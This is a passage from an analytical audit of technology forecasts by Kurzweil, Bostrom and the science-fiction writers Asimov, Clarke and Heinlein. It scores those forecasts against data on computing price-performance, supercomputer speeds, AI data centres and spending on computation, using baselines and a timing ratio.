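In a film based on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil has a computer character fail the Turing test in 2029 and pass it in 2033. Under the rules of his real bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, Kurzweil would lose. He asks whose picture of the future would then have been right, his or that of critics who think the event is centuries away. The question is reasonable, but answering it means comparing his forecast with someone else's rather than checking whether it came true, and that requires the other person's forecast in writing. Kapor bet only that no computer would pass by 2029, which doesn't commit him to the view that it will take centuries.

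None of the audits in the table makes such a comparison. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* asked Armstrong what score chance would have produced, and he replied that the predictions were too varied to have a chance rate, though he was sure Kurzweil had beaten "a dart throwing chimp". Chance is too low a baseline anyway, because even a person who knew nothing about technology would not predict that the Earth will leave its orbit.

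A sceptic who rejects every prediction is a better baseline. Someone who had said no to all 172 statements in 1999 would have matched 46 percent of the volunteers' judgements, compared with 42 percent for Kurzweil. On the list for 2019, the sceptic would have matched nearly three times as many judgements as Kurzweil. The sceptic isn't a better guide, because rejecting everything doesn't help distinguish smartphones from nanotube computers. But a score in the forties on a list of yes-or-no statements isn't proof of foresight by itself.

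The fairest comparison would be with a well-informed person of the time who judged each claim separately. One of Armstrong's readers remembered reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a teenager when it came out and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. If that copy turned up, it would provide a small baseline. Others pointed out that agreeing with a prediction is easier than thinking of it, so a reader who matched Kurzweil's score this way would have done only part of what he did.

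How much a baseline matters is easy to see with a little arithmetic. If *s* is the forecaster's share of correct predictions and *b* is the share the informed contemporary would have got right, then

skill = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

which is 0 for a forecaster who adds nothing and 1 for a perfect one. With *s* at 42 percent, a contemporary who got 30 percent would leave Kurzweil with a skill of 0.17, and one who got 42 percent would leave him with none. The same person has to grade both forecasters, because a lenient grader raises *b* as well as *s*. Kurzweil's 86 percent might shrink a good deal if he marked his contemporaries as kindly.

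There is some evidence that *b* was high for a few of his best-known successes. He gets much credit for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use networked computers to look things up. IEEE Spectrum points out that France had been handing out free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981, and that by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. However, the essay *Futurism's Track Record* holds, as an impression from reading many old predictions, that respectable opinion in any period greatly underestimates what will become feasible, and that futurists judge this far better but are too optimistic about timing. If so, scoring against a baseline would help Kurzweil on what became possible and hurt him on timing.

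### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The most serious attempt to account for difficulty is an audit of non-fiction by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned it from the firm Arb Research to learn whether forecasts decades ahead are ever any good. He chose the three writers because they were famous as novelists, so their fame would not depend on having guessed right. One reader doubted this, since science fiction that has aged badly is less likely to become a classic. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

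Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports the results for predictions made at least thirty years ahead. His percentages leave out predictions that Arb classed as ambiguous or as near misses. The last column below counts those predictions as wrong.

| | All | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 | All, near misses and ambiguous cases counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
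| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 48% | 35% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 58% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 6% | 28% |

Karnofsky rates Asimov as impressive, Clarke as solid and Heinlein as bad. He concludes that together they did about as well as one might expect of a reasonably thoughtful person trying anything, even though he thinks they were mostly guessing off the cuff. He places Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He also cites a 2002 study that rated as accurate about 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. He sees a pattern of people getting 40 to 50 percent of interesting predictions right while sounding much more confident than that.

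Luu thinks Karnofsky rounds up at every stage. Karnofsky drops near misses, though they are still misses, and counts "weakly true" predictions as "true" when he summarises Kurzweil's record. Arb's list of clear successes includes a passage by Asimov that only asks questions about computers in sport, and a sentence saying that something "may well" happen, which could not have been proved wrong. Karnofsky uses the record to argue that modern forecasts about AI deserve attention, but Luu objects that success on vague statements is little evidence of success on precise ones.

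The table largely supports the criticism of the near misses. Asimov's 73 percent on technology is based on 15 predictions, with 8 more left out. If all 8 were wrong, he would have 48 percent. But the three men would still rank in the same order, and Heinlein would still do very badly on the difficult predictions, where he got 1 right out of 17. Luu is also right that Karnofsky confuses judgements with predictions, though here the mistake works against Kurzweil. Karnofsky writes that 52 percent of the predictions for 2019 were flatly false, but that is the share of judgements.

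Arb's difficulty ratings are the closest thing to a baseline in any of these audits, but people assigned them in hindsight, and Karnofsky disputes one. Arb lowered the rating of Clarke's 1964 forecast that friends would be able to reach each other anywhere on Earth, which Karnofsky still considers one of the hard ones. Verdicts also changed. Arb offered a bounty for errors, and a reader of a version of Karnofsky's essay on the forum LessWrong challenged Arb's verdict that Heinlein was correct in forecasting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. The data collector changed the verdict to ambiguous and paid the reader, who thought the forecast was simply wrong.

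Automated grading doesn't yet settle these disputes either. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two OpenAI models, both since superseded, extract and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text across runs. Of the ten predictions that could be matched with Arb's, seven got the same grade, and Spicer's grades were generally harsher.

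### The scale used from here on

This audit uses the six verdicts and gives no partial credit. Grades like "weakly true" and "essentially correct" don't distinguish predictions that were late, half right or vague, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell how the predictions fell short. The audit gives predictions that came true late their own verdict, splits half-right sentences into two claims where the splitting rules allow it, and marks claims too vague to test as not scorable.

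Let *P* be the date on which the book appeared, *D* the last day its words allow, and *A* the day the criterion was first met. The timing ratio is

*r* = (*A* − *P*) / (*D* − *P*)

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Early | *r* is below ½ |
| On time | *r* is between ½ and 1 |
| Late | *r* is above 1 |
| Missed | The deadline has passed and the criterion is still unmet |
| Not yet due | The deadline is still to come and the criterion is unmet |
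| Not scorable | No date, no possible test, or a stated condition that failed |

The chess forecast, published in 1990 for 1998 and fulfilled in 1997, has a ratio of 0.88 and was on time. The translating telephone, published in 1999 for 2009 and fulfilled around 2019, has a ratio of about 2. The cut-off at ½ is arbitrary, but without one an author could write "by 2100" about everything and never be wrong about timing. An early arrival is a timing error, just as a late one is, because it also misleads anyone who relied on the forecast.

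Every "late" verdict includes the number of years, so readers who prefer Kurzweil's looser reading of his dates can apply it. The ratio also helps test his supporters' theories. If his forecasts were all ten years early, the ratios would shrink as the forecasts reached further ahead, whereas if he expected progress at twice its actual speed, they would stay near 2.

The same test applies to claims about rates. "Doubling every year for ten years" becomes a level, 1,024 times the starting point, and the auditor checks when the world reached it. An easy baseline for these claims is the growth rate measured when the book came out, carried forward unchanged. If that forecast landed closer to the outcome than the author's, the author's theory added nothing, whatever the verdict. Claims about events seldom have a growth rate to extend, so auditors have to compare them with what specialists were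 publishing at the time.

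## Scoring the price of computing

Many of Kurzweil's forecasts depend on how much computing $1,000 will buy. In chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that a computer needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) to match the human brain, and he expects $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020. His 2045 date rests on $1,000 buying 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ cps in the mid-2040s. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, nearly 60 times less than he had predicted for 2020.

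### Three dates for the same claim

The book gives three dates for brain-level computing at $1,000. Kurzweil's chart reaches that level, 10¹⁶ cps, in 2025. He then argues for an earlier date, about 2020, because special-purpose chips could raise price-performance a thousandfold and idle computers on the internet could raise it another hundredfold or more. A formula in the appendix gives 2023.

His figures for the 2030s are also inconsistent. In one passage, $1,000 buys computing equal to a thousand brains, or 10¹⁹ cps, by 2030. In another, it buys 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, or about 10²⁰ with special-purpose chips and borrowed machines.

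The audit uses the latest of the three dates for 10¹⁶, which is the most generous to Kurzweil. The prediction counts as correct if, by 31 December 2025, $1,000 buys hardware that can perform 10¹⁶ operations per second.

### A growth rate that itself rises

Kurzweil's main evidence for a rising growth rate is a chart in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). It plots the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. Steady exponential growth would make a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, but the points curve upwards. Kurzweil concluded that speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

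He fitted the points with a formula, which he used again in the 2005 book. If *S* is the number of cps that $1,000 buys, it simplifies to

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The formula gives 10⁻⁵ cps for 1900, about one calculation a day, and 10^9.4 cps for 2000. Its doubling time falls from 3.6 years in 1910 to 1.2 years in 2000, 11 months in 2025 and 8 months in 2045. Steady growth between the 1900 and 2000 values would have meant a doubling every 2.1 years. The constant −11 controls how sharply the curve bends, and those two values alone can't determine it. The forecast for 2045 therefore depends heavily on how well a few dozen machines from the early and middle twentieth century represent their time.

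Luu objects that very old data points make Kurzweil's fits curve upward, and describes the result as a cubic that Kurzweil rounded up to an exponential. The published formula for price-performance isn't a cubic, but it is open to the same objection.

The formula also starts too high. For 2004 it gives 2.7 × 10¹⁰ cps, while a note in the book puts the real figure at about 2,000 million instructions per second, or 2 × 10⁹. A likely explanation is in the 2001 essay, where Kurzweil assumed that from 2000 onwards computers would mostly perform "neural net connection calculations", which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones.

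Kurzweil offers a theory of why the line bends. Let *V* be the computing speed a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the spending on computing. He assumes that

*V* = *c*₁*W*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV*

so better knowledge makes better computers, and better computers, in greater numbers, add to knowledge faster. Combining the two equations gives *V* a growth rate of *c*₁*c*₂*N*. If spending stays constant, price-performance grows at a steady exponential rate. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate.

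Kurzweil's own figures contradict this model, which implies that the doubling time falls in inverse proportion to spending. He reports that semiconductor revenue grew 18 percent a year from 1958 to 2002, or about 1,400-fold in total. A doubling time of two years around 1958 should therefore have fallen to about twelve hours by 2002, but he puts it at one year. The feedback he describes may be real, but it must be far weaker than his equations assume, so the case for a rising growth rate rests on the shape of the plotted curve.

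### Choosing the outcome data

The best recent figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI and computing. For each quarter since 2023, it divides the combined computing power of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid for them, so widely sold chips count for more. Computing power per dollar rose 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years.

Comparing chips requires choosing a numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. A 32-bit number is accurate to about seven decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. To account for this, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the bit width of its numbers. For example, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second scores 8 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second.

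That series covers only three years, so the long-run growth rate has to come from elsewhere. An earlier study by Epoch AI used 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. These chips were originally built to draw images and now do most AI work. In the study, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for GPUs popular in machine learning and 2.95 years for the best GPU of each month.

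*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) extends the record to 2025 for the market leader. It finds that speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16 bits and every 1.67 years at 32 bits, but release prices also doubled about every five years. Allowing for price, the doubling times are

1 / (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) ≈ 2.0 years and 1 / (1/1.67 − 1/5.03) ≈ 2.5 years

The audit takes the level of price-performance from the sales data and uses the longer series to check the rate. Both choices favour Kurzweil, because the speeds are theoretical peaks that real programs rarely reach, and the prices leave out the rest of the server and the electricity. AI chips also specialise in the simple, repetitive arithmetic he had in mind. The price-performance of ordinary PC processors would fall much further short of his prediction.

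### Working out the gap

1. At the end of 2025, the average AI chip delivered 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second for each dollar of its price.
2. For $1,000, that is 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second.
3. Dividing by 8 gives 1.75 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second.
4. Kurzweil predicted 10¹⁶, which is 57 times as many.
5. A 57-fold gain takes about 5.8 doublings. At 1.74 years each, they will take ten years, so 10¹⁶ arrives around 2036.

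The verdict is *missed*. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, 36 to 66 percent a year, the arrival would fall between 2034 and 2039. With the longer series' doubling time of 2.46 years, it would be 2040.

Eight bits is a reasonable choice because AI programs can often use such low-precision numbers, but the verdict shouldn't depend on that choice. The comparison should also adjust for inflation, because Kurzweil's chart used constant dollars. American consumer prices rose by roughly two thirds between 2005 and the end of 2025, so his $1,000 corresponds to about $1,660.

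One could also object to using the average chip. In STVP's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2024), a transcript from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker describes the dots on Kurzweil's chart as the "price performance leaders of their day". The leader in Epoch AI's sales data is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. That figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, a price no outside buyer could have got.

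| What the test counts | $1,000 buys (end of 2025) | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ arrives at current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations, average chip | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 57 times | 2036 |
| 16-bit operations, average chip | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 114 times | 2037 |
| 32-bit operations, average chip | 4.4 × 10¹³ | 229 times | 2039 |
| 8-bit, average chip, 2005 dollars | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 34 times | 2034 |
| 8-bit, best chip | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 22 times | 2033 |
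| 1-bit, best chip, 2005 dollars | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 times | 2027 |

The claim fails in every row, though the shortfall varies more than a hundredfold. The last row is extremely lenient, since a one-bit operation can do little more than compare two bits.

The 32-bit row probably understates the real shortfall. It halves a chip's speed each time the numbers double in length, but chips tuned for short numbers usually lose more than half. However, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that 32-bit figures understate the performance available for AI, because developers now mostly train models with shorter numbers, which run faster.

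A separate estimate in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives a similar result. It assumes a chip of about 10¹⁵ FLOPS at about $40,000, or 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOPS for $1,000, which is 1/400 of 10¹⁶. This is lower than the 16-bit figure in the table because it is for an older, more expensive chip.

### What counts as a calculation

Kurzweil never defined a calculation as an eight-bit operation, so a defender could object to judging his figures by that definition. His 2001 essay is the best evidence for this defence. If his figures describe "neural net connection calculations", ordinary computer arithmetic is the wrong measure.

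AI chips are the right hardware for this comparison. In an artificial neural network, a connection calculation multiplies a signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a running total. AI chips do this more than anything else, and their makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. If each connection calculation counts once, as Kurzweil's phrase suggests, $1,000 buys half as many calculations and the shortfall doubles to a factor of 114.

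The data also already include the special-purpose chips that were supposed to bring the date forward. Google's and Amazon's AI chips are special-purpose designs, and Nvidia's have large sections devoted to AI arithmetic. Kurzweil expected such chips to give a thousandfold gain on top of his curve, but even with them the actual figures fall short of the curve itself.

Kurzweil cites estimates of the brain's capacity as low as 10¹⁴ cps, but chose 10¹⁶ to be conservative. By the eight-bit measure, $1,000 of average AI chips passed 10¹⁴ around the start of 2025, about eight years later than his formula, which passes it in 2016. A defender might instead use the lower target, which would satisfy the 2025 deadline, though not "around 2020", but Kurzweil worked out that deadline for the higher target.

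Kurzweil thinks such uncertainties hardly matter. He writes that if his estimate of the brain's capacity were a thousand times too low, the singularity would come only about eight years later. This follows from his assumption that the growth rate itself rises. At the measured rate, a thousandfold improvement takes 17 years, and a millionfold improvement takes 35 years where he expected 15. An error about what counts as a calculation would therefore delay the singularity by more than twice as long as he allowed for.

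### The growth rate and the later dates

The two longer-range claims aren't due yet. At the current rate, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ eight-bit operations per second around 2041, about a decade after Kurzweil's date. Reaching 10²⁶ by the end of 2045 would take 39 doublings in 20 years, or one every six months. At the current rate, those doublings would take until the 2090s. Kurzweil bases the singularity on the mid-2040s date in his text, but his own formula doesn't reach 10²⁶ until 2049.

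Getting to 10²⁶ would also need a different kind of computer. *GATE* estimates a ceiling on price-performance from the energy each operation needs and the cost of energy. This comes to about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS for $1,000, and Kurzweil's figure is about 30 million times higher. The estimate is uncertain, and *GATE* notes that other bottlenecks could stop progress sooner.

Kurzweil would reject the premise because he expects reversible computers, which avoid erasing information and so could in principle run on almost no energy. The physics is sound, but nobody sells such a machine, and a forecast for the 2040s that depends on one is far less secure than one that extends an existing trend.

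The doubling time for price-performance may have shortened, from about 2.5 years up to 2021 to 1.7 years since 2023, but the two figures measure different things and their uncertainty ranges overlap. Epoch AI puts the recent doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years, and the earlier one for machine-learning GPUs between 1.5 and 3.1. Most of the recent gains came in one jump. Price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2010 Kurzweil called the long-run growth "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential". Even if the recent speed-up lasts, 1.7 years is slower than the one-year doubling he reported when he wrote the book.

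The rising growth rate did not help him forecast 2025 either. The table below compares his two forecasts with two that start from his 2004 figure of 2 × 10⁹ cps and hold the growth rate constant. One uses the 400-day doubling time he gave in the book, and the other uses the 1.6-year doubling time that the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2001, which Epoch AI lists among earlier studies.

| Forecast available by 2005 | $1,000 buys in 2025 | Compared with 1.75 × 10¹⁴ |
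|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 5 × 10¹⁶ cps | 290 times too high |
| Kurzweil's chart, as he read it | 10¹⁶ cps | 57 times too high |
| Kurzweil's 400-day doubling, held constant | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ cps | 7 times too high |
| Nordhaus's 1.6-year doubling, held constant | 1.8 × 10¹³ cps | 10 times too low |

The units don't match perfectly, because the starting figure counts ordinary processor instructions. Measured in 32-bit operations, which are closer to what a PC of 2004 performed, the prediction from Nordhaus's rate is within a factor of three of the actual figure, while the prediction from Kurzweil's formula is more than a thousand times too high. Either constant rate would have given a more accurate prediction than a rising one.

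All these claims depend on a single measured quantity, so they form one group in the tally. The verdict for the only date that has passed is *missed*.

### Why the curve missed: the end of Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, engineers got faster chips almost free by shrinking transistors. The IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), the square of its voltage, and how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Capacitance falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power is then

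0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

of what it was. The transistor also takes up half the area, so a chip can hold twice as many of them, each running faster, and get no hotter. This is Dennard scaling.

Dennard scaling, the pattern in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power, broke down around 2005 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and this leakage rises steeply as the operating voltage falls. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses about as much power as before in half the space, and the chip overheats. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, but they could no longer raise the switching speed at the old rate.

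Kurzweil's one-year doubling time depended on that speed. In his 2001 essay, he explains that engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months and that the circuits also run twice as fast, "providing an overall quadrupling of computational power", which is equivalent to doubling every year. Without the gain in speed, the doubling time is two years, close to what Epoch AI and the Nvidia study measured.

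The 2005 book contains the same calculation for cost. In it, the price of a transistor halves every 1.6 years, but the cost per transistor cycle, which also accounts for speed, halves every 1.1 years.

According to Luu, chip engineers widely expected this at the time. They thought that Dennard scaling was about to end and that wiring delays would soon limit fast processors more than the transistors did. Luu remembers lecturers covering this in undergraduate classes. Luu also says that chip-makers had briefly made progress look faster than exponential by racing to beat the industry's official road map, and that few engineers expected the race to last. This account is partly one person's recollection, written long afterwards, but the book supports some of it. Kurzweil reports that Intel's processors had been running hotter and hotter and that the company was starting to put several processors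 on one chip. He presents this as a way to control heat and leaves his growth rate unchanged.

Putting many slower processors side by side, as GPUs do, kept price-performance growing after the old method failed. Something like this follows from Kurzweil's broader theory that a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. He expected flat silicon to reach its limits by about 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits to replace it, but the AI chips in the outcome data are still silicon.

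Much of the gain since then has been in low-precision arithmetic, which uses shorter numbers. In the Nvidia study, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. After allowing for rising prices, the amount of 64-bit computing a dollar buys took at least 3.5 years to double, and about 15 years by the slowest measure.

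## Scoring the size of the largest computers and the spending on them

Forecasts of the biggest computers did much better than forecasts of cheap ones. In the late 1990s Bostrom predicted when the world's fastest machine would match two estimates of the brain's computing power, and the fastest machine did so within the years he gave for each. Kurzweil's date for a brain-scale supercomputer was eleven months too early. His forecast that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030 has already come true on the most natural reading.

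### Two estimates of the brain

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) discusses some of the same topics as Bostrom's later book. He wrote the article in 1997 and added postscripts until March 2008. The audit scores it on the usual scale but leaves it out of the tally because it isn't a book.

His high estimate counts the signals that pass between neurons at their junctions, the synapses:

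10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses each × 10² signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits per second

Bostrom rounds this to 10¹⁷ operations per second, counting each bit as one operation without explaining why. He thinks the true figure cannot be much higher but could be much lower, because large pools of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

The low estimate comes from Moravec, who started with the retina because engineers already knew how to copy part of its work, finding edges in an image. He compared the retina with robot vision programs that do the same task. Scaling the result up to the whole brain gave 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1,000 per neuron.

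Scaling up from the retina assumes that the cortex is no more efficient than the retina. Bostrom finds that plausible, since evolution has probably optimised a simple task like edge-finding more thoroughly than abstract thought. But the low figure also requires programs that replace groups of about 1,000 neurons with much simpler code, and nobody knew how to write such programs for the cortex. In a 2005 postscript he adds that a similar calculation for early hearing also gave 10¹⁴.

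Simulating the brain in more detail takes far more computing. The Blue Brain project, which IBM and a Swiss institute launched in 2005, set out to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons on a machine running at 2.28 × 10¹³ FLOPS. Bostrom scales this up to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS for a whole brain. His own count of 10¹¹ neurons would make ten million columns, which would need 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, so he seems to have left out most of the neurons or made a tenfold arithmetic error.

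### Bostrom's dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. He assumed that speed would double every 12 or every 18 months. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target speed to the starting speed.

| Target | Doublings | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
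| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 to 2024 |

The dates he published for the high estimate fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10¹⁷ better than 10¹⁷, so the audit tests both.

The outcome data come from the TOP500, a list of the fastest known supercomputers that has appeared twice a year since 1993. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Entry is voluntary, so a secret machine may have passed a threshold before any listed machine did.

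| Threshold | First listed machine to pass it | List | Speed (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, United States | June 2005 | 1.37 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, United States | June 2008 | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁶ | K computer, Japan | November 2011 | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁷ | Summit, United States | June 2018 | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | Fugaku, Japan | June 2020 | 4.16 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁸ | Frontier, United States | June 2022 | 1.10 × 10¹⁸ |

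Both of Bostrom's forecasts were *on time*. With the end of each range as the deadline, the timing ratio is 0.68 for the low estimate and 0.76 for the high one (0.83 without the rounding). China's Sunway TaihuLight nearly reached 10¹⁷ in 2016, running at 9.3 × 10¹⁶ according to the blog post *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*.

A ten-year range is easy to hit, but the growth rates behind it were also about right. TOP500 (2026) ranks LineShine, a Chinese machine, first at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The record has doubled about every 17 months since 1997, which is between Bostrom's two rates. Growth has slowed, with each doubling taking 13 months up to 2008 and 23 months since 2018. Bostrom had warned that Moore's law would have little predictive power after about 2012.

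His trend was also more accurate than a manufacturer's plan. In 2000 he reported that IBM expected its Blue Gene machine to exceed 10¹⁵ operations per second around 2005. Speeds doubling every 12 months from 1997 would have reached that level in 2007, and Roadrunner, another IBM machine, reached it in 2008.

Bostrom added that leading AI laboratories should have comparable hardware within ten years of its first appearance. The deadline for the low estimate was 2015. In January of that year the Chinese search company Baidu described Minwa, a machine for training image-recognition programs, with a peak speed of 6 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second. The deadline for the high estimate would be 2028, but the laboratories already passed 10¹⁷ operations per second several years ago. This forecast was also *on time*.

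### Kurzweil's brain-scale supercomputer

In 2005 Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain's speed, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by the end of the decade. The criterion is therefore a machine this fast by 31 December 2010. The K computer reached that speed in November 2011, so the verdict is *late*, by eleven months.

This verdict depends on the unit. The audit scored the price of computing in eight-bit operations, and the same conversion would multiply a 64-bit speed by eight. Jaguar, the fastest machine of 2009, would then have reached 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and Kurzweil would have been on time. The audit keeps the 64-bit figure because people measured supercomputers that way in 2005, but there is a fair case for converting it.

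The verdict depends even more on the estimate of the brain.

| What the hardware must match | Date reached | Verdict on Kurzweil's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴, from the retina | June 2005 | Already true when the book came out |
| 10¹⁶, Kurzweil's figure | November 2011 | Late by eleven months |
| 10¹⁷, from counting signals | June 2018 | Late by over seven years |
| 2 × 10¹⁹, from detailed simulation | Not yet | Missed |

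Kurzweil gave his own threshold, so the audit uses it. Passing it is weak evidence that a machine has enough power for human-level intelligence, since the first and last rows differ by a factor of 200,000.

### The machines that left the list

The TOP500 list no longer tracks the largest computers. Weng Binkai (2026) reported in Chinese on the news site Guancha that only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest since the list began. The combined speed of all 500 had risen 4.4 percent in six months, to 1.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. The list's organisers said that growth had moved to "AI factories", the data centres that train and run AI models.

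Epoch AI estimates the size of those sites in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same speed. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It was 100,000 in September 2024, when the company now called SpaceXAI opened Colossus 1, and 760,000 in late May 2026, when Meta's Prometheus became the largest site.

The method notes in *Largest AI Data Center* define an H100 equivalent as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so Prometheus had a peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²¹. Dividing by eight to adjust for 64-bit numbers gives 1.9 × 10²⁰, about 85 times LineShine's speed. This overstates Prometheus's speed, because AI chips usually slow down by much more than a factor of eight when they switch to 64-bit numbers. But if such sites count as single computers, they are back within a factor of three of Bostrom's faster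 line, which doubles every 12 months and would have reached 5.5 × 10²⁰ by then.

These sites also use far more electricity than LineShine, which uses 42 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Epoch AI works partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment and reports that about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

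A data centre's speed doesn't show how much computation went into training a model, because companies also use these sites to serve customers and run experiments. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of operations. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes the rate in its title from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. That rate is more than twice as fast as any Bostrom assumed for hardware.

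Recent training runs may be smaller than this trend suggests. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and some used considerably less. The post takes the figure from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer. A reply to the Shortform post argues that the largest models probably used more. Prometheus could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than a day at its peak speed. A brain would need about 30 years at Bostrom's high estimate of its speed and about 300 years at Kurzweil's.

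### Spending on computation

Kurzweil wrote that the world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation and that this would "conservatively" rise to $10¹² by 2030. Tenfold growth over 25 years is 9.6 percent a year, well above the growth of the world economy, so the claim wasn't trivial.

He doesn't define spending on computation. AI Impacts shows that he multiplies the figure by the computing speed a dollar buys to get the capacity built each year, which rules out software, staff and electricity. The figure should include ordinary computers, which made up most of the market in 2005.

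The usual figures for AI spending don't match this definition. According to the news agency Xinhua's November 2026 report *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centres. At that rate, its data-centre revenue would be about $430 billion a year, but this covers only one seller. Quartz (2026) gives the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft as $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, with a projection of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Those sums include land and buildings and leave out every other buyer. Adding them to Nvidia's revenue would count many of the same chips twice.

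| What counts as spending on computation | Yearly amount | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | About $430 billion at the latest rate | Not yet due |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $600–700 billion, projected for 2026 | Not yet due |
| All new computing hardware, including PCs and phones | Over $1 trillion | On time |

The third row fits Kurzweil's argument best. Buyers spend several hundred billion dollars a year on PCs and phones, and data-centre hardware brings the total above $1 trillion. The verdict is *on time*. If he meant 2005 dollars, the target is about $1.7 trillion, which spending may not have reached yet, but the deadline is the end of 2030.

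Kurzweil expected this spending to add at least 10²⁶ cps a year by the early 2030s. Chip-makers had sold about 20.2 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, so roughly 70 percent of those chips date from 2025. Together, the 2025 chips can perform 2.8 × 10²² eight-bit operations per second, about 1/3,600 of Kurzweil's figure.

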